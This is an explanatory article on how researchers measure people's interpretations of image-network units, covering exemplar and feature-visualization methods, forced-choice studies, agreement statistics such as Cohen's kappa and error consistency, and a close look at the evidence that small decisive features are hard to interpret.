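# Human agreement when interpreting neural network units: small decisive features and mixed evidence

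## What are people shown when they interpret a network unit?

An artificial neural network for images is a long series of calculations that turns the pixels of a photograph into an output, such as the category "traffic light". Engineers choose how the calculations are arranged, and an automatic training procedure sets the millions of numbers used in them. Nobody decides what the intermediate steps compute, so people who want to know have to find out afterwards. A common method is to pick one component of the network (a unit), gather images that make it respond strongly, and look for what those images have in common.

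Interpreting a unit by the images that activate it is a practice from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat the study of artificial units as the same procedure applied to a neural network.

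Interpreting a unit usually produces a short label for what it detects, such as "curves" or "dog fur". The label is somebody's reading of a handful of images, so agreement between readers matters. If several people label the same images differently, the published label may reflect its author more than the network. The author's confidence does little to guard against this. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people to describe features of six image networks in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, at 3.68, but independent descriptions agreed least for that network. Agreement does not prove that a label is correct, since people can share a mistake. Some agreement also arises by chance, which statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for.

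### Units, activations and receptive fields

A convolutional network, the type in most of these experiments, processes an image with filters, which are small grids of numbers. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. This gives a new grid, the response map, with one number per position. Each later layer slides its own filters over the maps from the layer before.

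In most of this literature, a unit is one such map (also called a channel or feature map). To describe a unit's response to a whole image, researchers have to reduce the map to a single number, its activation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) averaged over all positions, and later studies in the same line did the same. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut the image into square patches, and a unit has one response per patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14 patches, so each unit has 196 responses.

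Each number in a response map depends on a limited region of the original image, its receptive field. In the first layer that region is as large as the filter. It grows with depth, because every later filter combines several neighboring positions that each already cover a region. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a network with a single path from input to output:

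r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

The sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers with filters 3 wide and stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the width becomes 11. At the last layer, the receptive field is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, an early network, and 483 in the later ResNet-50, which is wider than a 224-pixel image.

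These widths are upper limits on the region that influences a unit's response. Pixels near the center have more influence because they have more paths to the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the region with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A strong response at one position therefore indicates only roughly where its cause lies in the image, and less precisely in deeper layers.

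### Natural exemplars

The simplest evidence is a set of real photographs. A researcher runs a large collection through the network and keeps the images that activate the unit most strongly. Nguyen and colleagues describe using nine images as common practice.

Photographs usually contain several features at once. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its exemplars would probably all show birds, so a viewer could just as easily conclude that it responds to beaks, claws or blue sky. The decisive feature, meaning the part or property of the image that causes the response, is in every picture, but so are several other candidates. Nine images may also show only one of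 several things the unit responds to.

### Feature visualizations

People can instead be shown a feature visualization, which is a synthetic image that a computer has adjusted until it activates the unit strongly. The computer starts from random noise and calculates how much a small change to each pixel would raise the activation. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The computer then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process many times. This method is called gradient ascent. The network itself stays fixed.

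Activation alone makes a bad target. Nguyen and colleagues show a noise image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a network and that no person would recognize as a pepper, or as anything. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran into the same high-frequency patterns. They trace them partly to layers that skip positions, which leave a checkerboard in the gradient, and admit that they do not fully understand the rest. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural:

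x* = arg max [ a(x) − λ · R(x) ]

Here x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation, R(x) the regularization penalty and λ a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Each step then becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes. One common penalty, total variation, measures the differences between neighboring pixels, so that noise costs a lot and smooth areas cost little.

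The penalty suppresses edges and fine texture along with the noise, because they are also differences between neighboring pixels. This matters especially for small features, although I know of no reason to think the loss is equally bad for every unit. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) replaced the penalty with a constraint. They describe the image as a sum of wave patterns, fix the strength of each pattern at its average in natural photographs, and let the optimization change only how the patterns line up. Colin and colleagues used this method for their synthetic images in 2026.

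Supporters of feature visualization argue that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds only to birds, for example, the image need not include a branch. But a single synthetic image can also mislead. Olah and colleagues show one with eyes and downward curves, which suggests a unit for the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images at once and added a term that pushed them apart, some had no eyes and one curved upward, so fur texture was the better interpretation. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. However, the extra term can also add unrelated details, including eyes, just to make the images differ.

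Synthetic images also produce activations far outside the range of ordinary images. In the study by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did.

### One forced-choice trial

Borowski and colleagues turned the informal practice of looking at such images into a test with right and wrong answers. Participants in their laboratory saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit of GoogLeNet (an image network also known as Inception V1) on one side of a screen, and nine that weakly activate it on the other. In a given block of trials, the references were either natural exemplars or feature visualizations. Between the two sets were two query images, always real photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly.

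The participant had to choose which query image also activated the unit strongly. Someone guessing would be right half of the time. The participant clicked 1 ("not confident"), 2 or 3 ("very confident") next to the chosen image, so one click recorded both the choice and the confidence. There was no time limit. After the click, a green frame marked the correct image. For participants without a technical background, the experimenter described the strong references as the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked which query image would be another favorite.

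The images came from 50,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard labeled collection, ranked by the average response each produced. The strongly activating query image ranked between 91 and 110, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. These extremes were chosen to find out how well people can do at best. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same kind of trial online for nine networks. They also tried query images closer to the middle of the range, and accuracy dropped sharply.

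In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, different participants saw different exemplars and query images for the same unit, so disagreement among the ten answers about a unit could come from the people or from the images. Zimmermann and colleagues instead built several fixed trials per unit and collected three answers to each.

Participants can also answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the weak references show corn and so does one query image. The participant can rule that image out and choose correctly without understanding the strong references. Some participants told Borowski and colleagues that they did this. To measure how much it helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it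 was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Part of the score in this kind of trial therefore measures elimination, and the size of that part varies by network.

Their own experiments drop the second query image. Participants see one feature visualization, nine natural exemplars and a heatmap for each exemplar that marks the regions responsible for the unit's response. They then either click where they expect the feature in a new image or describe the feature in a sentence.

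### What "small" means

Borowski and colleagues suspected that some units are hard to interpret because "very small object parts" such as eyes determine the response. "Small" can mean at least three things here, and a part can easily be small in one sense but not in another.

A feature's size on screen affects how easily participants can see it. In the laboratory setup, one screen pixel covered about 0.024 degrees of the visual field, so an eye in the picture that was 30 pixels wide covered about 0.7 degrees, roughly a third of a thumb's width at arm's length. If a feature is too small on screen, enlarging the picture fixes that. In online studies, the size participants see also depends on their screen and how far they sit from it.

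A feature takes up the same share of an image at any display size. For example, an eye measuring 30 by 30 pixels covers 1.8% of a 224 by 224 image. A participant with perfect eyesight can still overlook it because the rest of the image contains so many other things to notice.

The share of the response map that a detail occupies is a property of the network, and the participant cannot see it. With positions 16 pixels apart, the same eye overlaps between 4 and 9 of the 196 cells, but wide receptive fields can spread the strong responses beyond those cells. In transformers, where patches exchange information across the whole image, a response can even appear away from the part of the image that caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this on features that a second network had extracted from a transformer's activations. The researchers started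 from a blank image, put patches back in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the response returned. Even for features with a local response, ordering the patches by estimated causal effect worked modestly better than ordering them by response strength.

### Averages, maxima and the images people get to see

The third meaning has a direct effect on which images become references, because the ranking depends on how one turns the map into a number. Take a 14 by 14 map. A response of 10 in a single cell, with zeros elsewhere, averages 10/196, or 0.05. The same response in 49 cells, a quarter of the map, averages 2.5. For the single cell to catch up, its response would have to be 490. The alternative is to rank images by their strongest single response, and the order then changes completely:

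| Response map (196 cells) | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in one cell, 0 elsewhere | 0.05 | 10 |
| 10 in 49 cells, 0 elsewhere | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 in every cell | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 in one cell, −0.1 elsewhere | −0.05 | 10 |

When images are ranked by average response, one with a faint response everywhere scores about twenty times higher than one with a strong response in one place. The case in the last row could realistically occur because Borowski and colleagues read the responses at a stage where they can still be negative. A slightly negative background is then enough to rank an image with one strong, small response below an image with no response at all. Ranking by the maximum has the opposite weakness, because it scores the first two images equally and a single outlier can put an image at the top.

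Feature visualization involves the same choice, between optimizing one position of the map and optimizing the whole channel. Olah and colleagues describe both options and used the channel for most of their images, as did Borowski and colleagues. When the whole channel is optimized, repeating the pattern across the image is an easy way to raise the score, so a feature that is small in photographs can fill the synthetic image.

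Ranking images by average activation selects against small features before any participant sees a picture. This follows from the arithmetic, though no experiment described here tested it. If the dataset has close-ups or crowds of eyes, the exemplars for a unit that responds to eyes will show those. If it doesn't, weak responses to the rest of the scene can determine the ranking, and the nine reference images may have less in common than the unit's strongest responses would suggest. The average also determines the correct answer, so a participant who spots the small feature that excites the unit most could, in principle, choose the image with the higher maximum activation and be marked wrong.

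## How is agreement between interpreters measured?

If several participants notice the same small detail and all choose the query image that counts as wrong, they agree with each other but not with the network. Agreement among participants and agreement with the network therefore need separate scores.

Researchers measure accuracy, agreement and consistency. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the network's response. Agreement is the share of trials on which two people give the same answer, right or wrong. Consistency is the share of repeated trials on which one person gives the same answer both times.

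### People can agree and all be wrong

Five people could look at the feather unit's exemplars, which all show birds, and conclude that the unit detects beaks. If all five then pick a close-up of a beak over a feather pillow, their agreement is 100% but their accuracy is 0%.

Something like this probably happened in an experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more strongly. On one of the 18 units, they did clearly worse than 50%. People who guess score near 50%, so a score well below that means several people followed a cue that pointed to the wrong answer. Participants judged only ten image pairs for that unit, though, so the cue may be specific to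 those pictures rather than to the unit.

A single trial is much weaker evidence. If five people guess, all five are wrong on 1 trial in 32, on average. In each version of the task, five people answered each of the 180 image pairs, so guessing alone would produce about five or six pairs on which everyone is wrong, and as many on which everyone is right.

### The same person twice

Borowski and colleagues tested participants' consistency by repeating 18 trials at the end of the laboratory session, six each with natural, synthetic and no reference images. Participants mostly repeated their answers when they had reference images, and did so less often without them.

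This result is hard to interpret because repeating a trial tested memory as well as interpretation. Many participants said they remembered the trials, and a green frame had shown them the correct image after their first attempt. Accuracy rose most in the condition without references, which fits this explanation, since participants there had nothing to interpret and could improve mainly by remembering the answer. It is also unclear how typical the 18 trials were, because the study describes them in one passage as randomly chosen and in another as those with the highest and lowest confidence.

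How consistently people repeat their own answers limits how much agreement to expect between them. If two people interpret a unit in exactly the same way, but each slips on 10% of trials by misclicking or losing attention, they give the same answer on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of trials. Each would also match their own earlier answers 82% of the time. If two people agree with each other as often as each agrees with themselves, there is no sign that they interpret the unit differently.

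### Cohen's kappa

Two people who guess on a two-choice task agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of trials on which two people agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated. p_exp is calculated by multiplying the two people's frequencies for each possible answer and adding the products. If both choose the left image half of the time, p_exp is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when agreement is below chance.

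Two people who are each right on 67% of trials would have a kappa of about 0.12 if they answered independently, all trials were equally hard, and the correct image was on the left as often as on the right. Both would be right on 0.67 · 0.67 = 44.9% of trials and both would be wrong on 0.33 · 0.33 = 10.9%. With only two options, they give the same answer when both are wrong, so they would agree on 55.8% of trials. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.558 − 0.5) / 0.5.

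Under these conditions kappa equals (2a − 1)², where a is the accuracy. Kappa is the same for accuracies of 67% and 33%, so it can't be used to tell whether people share a correct or a mistaken interpretation. Kappa also rises quickly with accuracy. Borowski and colleagues found an average accuracy of 92% with natural exemplars and 82% with synthetic images. Independent participants with these accuracies would have kappas of 0.71 and 0.41, even if they had nothing in common except usually being right.

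Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. If one person copies the other's answer on some trials and otherwise answers at random, giving each answer as often as the other person does, kappa equals the share of copied answers. Two people with a kappa of 0.12 therefore agree as often as if one had copied 12% of the other's answers and answered the rest at random.

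### Error consistency

Since accuracy alone can raise kappa, one may want to know whether people agree more than their accuracy predicts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, answer this with error consistency. They apply kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, instead of to the answers themselves. For two people with accuracies a₁ and a₂, chance agreement becomes

p_exp = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂)

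In the example above this is 55.8%, the same as the observed agreement, so error consistency is 0, while kappa on the answers is 0.12. On a two-choice task both measures use the same observed agreement and differ only in the chance agreement they subtract. The table shows four ways two people can each be right on 67% of trials, again with the correct side balanced.

| How the two people's errors relate | Agreement | Kappa on answers | Error consistency |
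|---|---|---|---|
| They never make an error on the same trial | 34% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Independent, all trials equally hard | 56% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both know the answer on the same 34% of trials and guess on the rest | 67% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| They make errors on exactly the same trials | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, having some trials that are easy for both people raises the score, even if they have different ideas of what the unit responds to. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the difference between observed and expected agreement is twice the covariance between the two observers' correctness. This difference is positive whenever they tend to be right on the same items, whatever the reason.

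A high value can therefore come from a shared strategy or from a mixture of easy and hard trials. In the occlusion experiment, participants with reference images were right on 66% to 67% of trials, and average kappas were as high as 0.40, depending on which participants were compared. A kappa of 0.40 is higher than independent answers to equally hard trials would give on either version of the measure, but it does not show which explanation is right.

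Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list. In one of their experiments, ten people viewed images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose the object from 16 categories. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between people, but 0.07 between people and the network ResNet-50.

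Error consistency has another weakness when there are more than two options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two people who were always wrong in different ways would count as perfectly consistent. The paper's alternative measure gives the same result as error consistency when there are only two options, so the problem does not affect the forced-choice experiments.

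High accuracy combined with few trials affects estimates of error consistency. If only one person is right on every trial, error consistency is 0 however many errors the other makes, and if both are, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues recommend an accuracy of around 75% and no more than 90%, but accuracy for natural exemplars was 92%. They also recommend at least 1,000 trials per person, because even 400 trials leave a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide.

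Participants in the occlusion experiment answered 18 main trials each. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty interval for a single pair's agreement would be about 0.8 wide. Averaging over many pairs gives a much steadier result, but it does not show which people interpret units alike.

### What each kind of task can show

Not every task allows every measure. Agreement always requires several people to judge the same material, while accuracy does not.

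| Task | What accuracy is based on | What agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two images | The image that activates the unit more | Several people with the same reference and query images |
| Answer yes or no for one image | Whether the unit responds above some threshold | Several people with the same reference and query images |
| Click on an image | A heatmap of the unit's response | Several clicks on the same query image, after the same references |
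| Describe the unit in words | How well the text fits the reference images | Several descriptions based on the same references |
| Rate on a scale | Nothing, if the rating is an opinion | Several ratings of the same item |

In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw different images, which makes the average accuracy less dependent on particular photographs. But because no two participants answered the same trial, kappa can't be calculated between them. In the occlusion experiment, groups of five saw identical images, which gives ten pairs of participants to compare in each group.

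Forced choice has a fixed chance level and keeps the answers balanced, but people can agree and score above chance by ruling out one query image, without having learned what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues measured 60% accuracy for ResNet-50 with uninformative references, which is what people would score if they could rule out one image on 20% of trials and guessed on the rest. If everyone could do so on the same trials, kappa on the answers would be 0.20.

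### Why rare features lower kappa

In a yes/no task, participants see one new image at a time and decide whether it contains the feature. This is closer to how people use a label in practice, and it separates missed features from false alarms. But any given feature is absent from most images, so most correct answers are "no", which lowers kappa even if participants are just as careful.

Suppose two people each make an independent error on 5% of images, whether or not the feature is there. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. The frequency of the feature doesn't change this, but it changes how much agreement to expect by chance:

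| Share of images with the feature | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 90.5% | 65% | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 83% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 89% | 0.14 |

The low kappa values correctly reflect how little information a "yes" carries when the feature is rare. When 5% of images contain the feature, half of all "yes" answers are false alarms. If one person says yes, the other agrees only half of the time, compared with 95% of the time for a "no". The low values don't mean that rare features are harder to recognize, because both people have the same error rate in every row.

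If small features also appear in fewer images, a study may find a lower kappa for them only because they are rare. Researchers can avoid this by showing equal numbers of images with and without the feature, or by reporting agreement separately for "yes" and "no" answers.

Data from a different field show that label frequencies can raise or lower kappa. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether a language model's written reasoning was faithful. On one set of 1,531 cases, they agreed 70.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. If both had used the two labels equally often, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.41. On another set, they agreed on only 50.9% of cases, but kappa was still 0.11 because they leaned toward opposite labels, which lowered chance agreement to about 45%.

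### Clicks and descriptions

A click shows where someone expects the feature, which a choice between two whole images cannot. Colin and colleagues score it against a heatmap of the query image. Let p be the share of heatmap pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

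A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If the response covers much of the image, m might be 0.5, and a click on a pixel with a higher value than 95% of the others scores 0.95. If the response is concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.9, and the same click scores only 0.75.

Averaged over all pixels, a person clicking at random would score 0.75 − m/2, not always the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance level. This average is 0.5 for m = 0.5 and 0.3 for m = 0.9. Random clicks therefore score lower on concentrated features, so the scoring does not favor small features.

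The design covers many features rather than collecting many clicks on each image. It can therefore show how well people locate a model's features on average, but it gives little evidence about whether two people would click in the same place. The heatmap is itself an estimate of what drives the response, but when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, the broad ranking of the models stayed the same.

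Free-text descriptions show what people think without giving them options to choose from, but they are hard to compare. For example, "dog fur" and "the coat of a furry animal" mean nearly the same thing but share no words. Colin and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then averaged the cosine similarity between embeddings over all pairs of people who had described the same feature. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

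Unlike kappa, this similarity is not corrected for chance. Descriptions of two unrelated features can be somewhat similar because both describe parts of photographs, so judging whether a score such as 0.45 is high requires knowing the average similarity between descriptions of different features. Colin and colleagues use this kind of baseline for a separate score, plausibility, which compares each description with crops from the reference images. Descriptions paired with crops from other features score 0.19. Plausibility is the closest measure to accuracy in this task, and it can be low even when everyone writes the same description.

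### Ratings on a scale

Ratings are the easiest answers to collect, but they usually measure opinions. Borowski and colleagues showed all participants the same three units and asked how intuitively the synthetic images explained the natural ones, on a slider from −100 to +100. The average was close to neutral, but individual ratings varied greatly. An average near zero can occur when some people find the images very helpful and others find them useless.

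Kappa treats any two different ratings as equally far apart, so 4 and 5 disagree as much as 1 and 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account:

α = 1 − D_obs / D_exp

D_obs is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_exp is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among items. With numerical ratings, disagreement can be the squared difference, so 4 versus 5 counts as 1 and 1 versus 5 counts as 16. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

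*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) reports an alpha that looks very poor, alongside an agreement rate that looks good. Its "Manifestation Unit Protocol" stores statistics about a network's components in structured records, which a chatbot uses to answer questions about the network. Nine people rated the chatbot's answers about a network for face images on seven scales from 1 to 5, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. The raters did not look at reference images or interpret any units themselves, so the study doesn't directly measure whether people agree on what a unit detects.

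Alpha averaged 0.021 over the seven scales. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.022. Yet 78.4% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, and 32.1% were identical. For answers about a second network, which classifies small photographs, alpha was −0.009 and 75.9% of pairs were within one point.

Both numbers can be right because most ratings were high, averaging about 4. Suppose people ignored the answers and drew their ratings at random, with 35% fives, 35% fours, 25% threes and 5% twos. Their average would be 4.0, 31% of pairs would be identical and 75.5% would be within one point. This invented distribution nearly reproduces the published agreement rates without any agreement about individual answers. If people used all five ratings equally often, random ratings would be within one point only 52% of the time, and 78% would be much stronger evidence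 of agreement.

Chouman and colleagues argue that the low alpha reflects differences in strictness, because experts gave lower ratings than beginners. They also argue that ratings within one point of each other are in strong practical agreement. For the face network, experts averaged 3.76 and beginners 4.17. This 0.41-point gap adds about 0.17 to the average squared difference between an expert's rating and a beginner's. The agreement rates imply an average squared difference of at least 1.3, so the gap explains roughly an eighth of it. Individual raters may differ in strictness more than the group averages do, but we can't conclude from the published numbers that they would agree on which answers were better after correcting for strictness.

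## Where does the claim that small features are hard to interpret come from?

The claim comes from an appendix to the study by Borowski and colleagues, which used a forced-choice test to measure how well people read reference images. After their first experiment, the researchers looked at the images participants had seen for individual units and listed five things that might have made some units difficult, including very small decisive parts such as eyes. They presented the link between size and difficulty as an impression. They had counted the correct answers for each unit but had not measured the size of any decisive feature.

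### The experiment behind the list

All ten participants knew convolutional networks, most had some experience with feature visualization, and none knew the purpose of the experiment. Each judged 45 units of Inception V1, a network of nine modules that each process their input along four parallel branches. Three branches apply filters that are 1, 3 or 5 positions wide, and the fourth, the pooling branch, first keeps only the strongest response in each small neighborhood. Borowski and colleagues drew 36 units at random, one from every branch of every module. They picked the other nine by hand, one from the pooling branch of each module, because these looked easy to interpret.

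Every participant judged each unit once with synthetic reference images, once with natural ones and once with none, seeing different query photographs each time, which gives 450 answers per condition. Average accuracy was 82% (±4 points) with synthetic images and 92% (±2 points) with natural ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without references it was close to 50%, so the query images alone helped little. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images than with synthetic ones, and more often very confident. Natural images also helped more than synthetic ones in a second experiment with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople.

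At 92% accuracy, about 36 of 450 answers were wrong, or fewer than one per unit. With synthetic images, about 81 were wrong. Any explanation of why some units are harder than others has to be based on these errors.

People did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the random ones. The difference was not significant when each type of reference was tested separately (p = 0.18 for synthetic and 0.59 for natural images), but it was when both types were combined (p = 0.035). With natural images, accuracy on the random units was already so high that there was little room for improvement. Still, how easy a unit looked to researchers was at best a weak guide to how people would perform on it, and the list of suspected causes relies on the same kind of judgment.

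Carelessness probably explains few of the errors, since participants missed only 2 of 180 catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image. The repeated trials at the end of the session add little. If they were the three most and three least confident trials per condition, as the detailed results state, they leave out trials where people had some idea but were not sure. The results also combine all units, so they can't show whether people's answers about small features are less stable than their other answers.

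### Five suspected causes

For the analysis by unit, Borowski and colleagues counted how many of the ten participants were right, separately for synthetic and natural references. They warn that ten answers per unit may be noisy. Depth in the network made little difference, although units in the lowest and highest modules seemed slightly harder. The units that everyone got right seemed to respond to clear object parts, such as those that distinguish dogs from humans, or to clear shapes, such as round as opposed to edgy ones. For the difficult units they suspected one or more of the following:

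- The reference images are so diverse that it is unclear what they share.
- What the images share does not match any familiar concept.
- The evidence conflicts, because a query image has something in common with both the strong and the weak references.
- The decisive features seem to be very small object parts, such as eyes, or round, earth-colored shapes.
- Simple cues, such as the orientation of lines, look random in the synthetic images.

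Four units illustrate all five causes, and some illustrate more than one. In the main text, the researchers mention diverse references, unfamiliar concepts and conflicting evidence, but not small parts or random-looking lines. They also admit that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image, and did not know how people had done it. So their sense of how hard a unit should be did not always match the results.

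If anything, the interviews after the experiment point the other way. When Borowski and colleagues asked participants which strategies they had used, many mentioned small local structures and small objects, along with colors, edges and repeated patterns. People evidently noticed small details and tried to use them, but we can't tell from the interviews whether they were right on those trials.

### The unit with the eyes

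Only one unit illustrates the suspicion that small features are hard to interpret. It was drawn at random from the pooling branch of mixed4a, the third of the nine modules. Borowski and colleagues describe its decisive feature as small and give eyes as the example.

The same unit is also their example of conflicting evidence. One participant saw a frog as the strongly activating query image. The frog fit the strong synthetic references, which contained eyes and earthy colors. But it also fit the weak synthetic references, which contained eyes and shapes that looked like limbs. If someone had found this unit difficult, we could not tell whether the size of the eyes or the conflict between the two sets of references caused the difficulty.

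It isn't even clear that the unit responds to eyes. The weak references were optimized to lower the unit's response as far as possible, so if eyes raised it, we would not expect to see them there, unless the term added to make the nine images differ had introduced them. The earthy color or the round shape may matter more. Covering the eyes in a few photographs and measuring the change in activation would have helped to settle this, but the unit-by-unit analysis relied on looking at the images.

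Participants did not find the unit difficult. Eight of ten chose correctly with synthetic references and nine of ten with natural ones, close to the averages of 8.2 and 9.2 across all 45 units.

### What ten answers can show

The unit's scores are also too imprecise to rule out the claim. A unit's true accuracy is the share of correct answers it would receive from a very large number of similar participants on similar images. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the true accuracy were 44%, a score of eight or higher would occur only about once in 40 attempts, as would a score of eight or lower if it were 97%. The table gives this 95% range for every unit that Borowski and colleagues discuss as an easy or difficult example.

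| Unit (module, branch) | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images | What the researchers noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed5a, pooling, hand-picked | 10 of 10 (69–100%) | 10 of 10 (69–100%) | Easy example |
| mixed4a, pooling | 8 of 10 (44–97%) | 9 of 10 (55–100%) | Small eyes, conflicting evidence |
| mixed3a, filter width 3 | 7 of 10 (35–93%) | 8 of 10 (44–97%) | Stripes clear in natural images, unclear in synthetic ones |
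| mixed4d, filter width 5 | 4 of 10 (12–74%) | 9 of 10 (55–100%) | Diverse synthetic images |
| mixed5b, filter width 5 | 9 of 10 (55–100%) | 4 of 10 (12–74%) | Diverse natural images |

If the unit with the eyes really were much harder than average, with a true accuracy of 62% instead of 82% for synthetic images, ten people would still give eight or more correct answers about one time in five. So a normal score from ten people doesn't support the claim, and it is only weak evidence against it.

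The two hardest units were in mixed4d and mixed5b. If all 45 units had been equally difficult, at least one would still have scored four or lower with synthetic images about 15% of the time, so the mixed4d unit's low score could be bad luck. With natural images, where the average is higher, the corresponding probability is only about 0.2%, so the mixed5b unit, or at least its set of images, was almost certainly harder than the rest. That unit alone accounts for six of the roughly 36 wrong answers with natural references.

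Borowski and colleagues attribute both low scores to the diversity of the reference images, not to small features. The results fit this explanation fairly well, because each unit scored low with only one type of reference and nine out of ten with the other. A tiny decisive feature would stay tiny in the query photographs whichever references a person had seen. Some references might still show the feature more clearly than others, since a synthetic image can enlarge a detail and repeat it across the whole picture. That might help explain why natural images were so much worse for the mixed5b unit, but not why synthetic images were worse for the mixed4d unit.

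None of these scores measures agreement, because no two participants answered the same trial. If eight people answered correctly and two didn't, those two may have interpreted the unit the same way as the others but seen less typical photographs. Each unit's score therefore reflects the difficulty of both the unit and the images.

The appendix supports the claims that some units are harder to interpret than others and that the choice of reference images can matter a great deal for a particular unit. Its only evidence linking small features to wrong answers is one unit with ordinary scores. To test the link, researchers would need to take many units, estimate the size of each unit's decisive feature without knowing the scores, and then compare the sizes with the scores.

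### Minimal recognizable patches

Research on human vision gives a separate reason to expect trouble with small details. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognize. They started with ten grayscale images, each of a different kind of object, and made five slightly reduced versions of each by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If at least half of the viewers recognized a version, they reduced it again in the same five ways and showed the results to new people. They continued until they reached a "minimal recognizable configuration", a patch that people recognized but whose five reduced versions were each recognized by less than 50% of viewers.

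About 14,000 people judged 3,553 patches online, with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each photograph, because seeing a larger patch would have revealed what the smaller ones showed. All patches appeared at 100 by 100 pixels, so the smaller ones took up the same space on the screen but contained less information.

Recognition fell sharply, by an average of 57 percentage points, between a minimal patch and the worst of its five reduced versions. Part of this drop comes from the method, which takes the largest of five differences and stops the search only where recognition crosses 50%. But if each participant judged one patch from each of the ten photographs, each patch received about 40 answers, and chance errors would inflate the largest difference by roughly 10 points. That would leave most of the drop unexplained.

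The detail lost at the threshold can be tiny. In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) studied which parts and relations people rely on in such patches. In a minimal image of a horse's head, the eye may consist of one or two pixels. In one manipulation, the researchers removed the dark point that marks the eye by giving at most four pixels the color of their neighbors. They made similar changes to other relations, such as the straightness of a bicycle's tubes, and recognition fell significantly for many of them.

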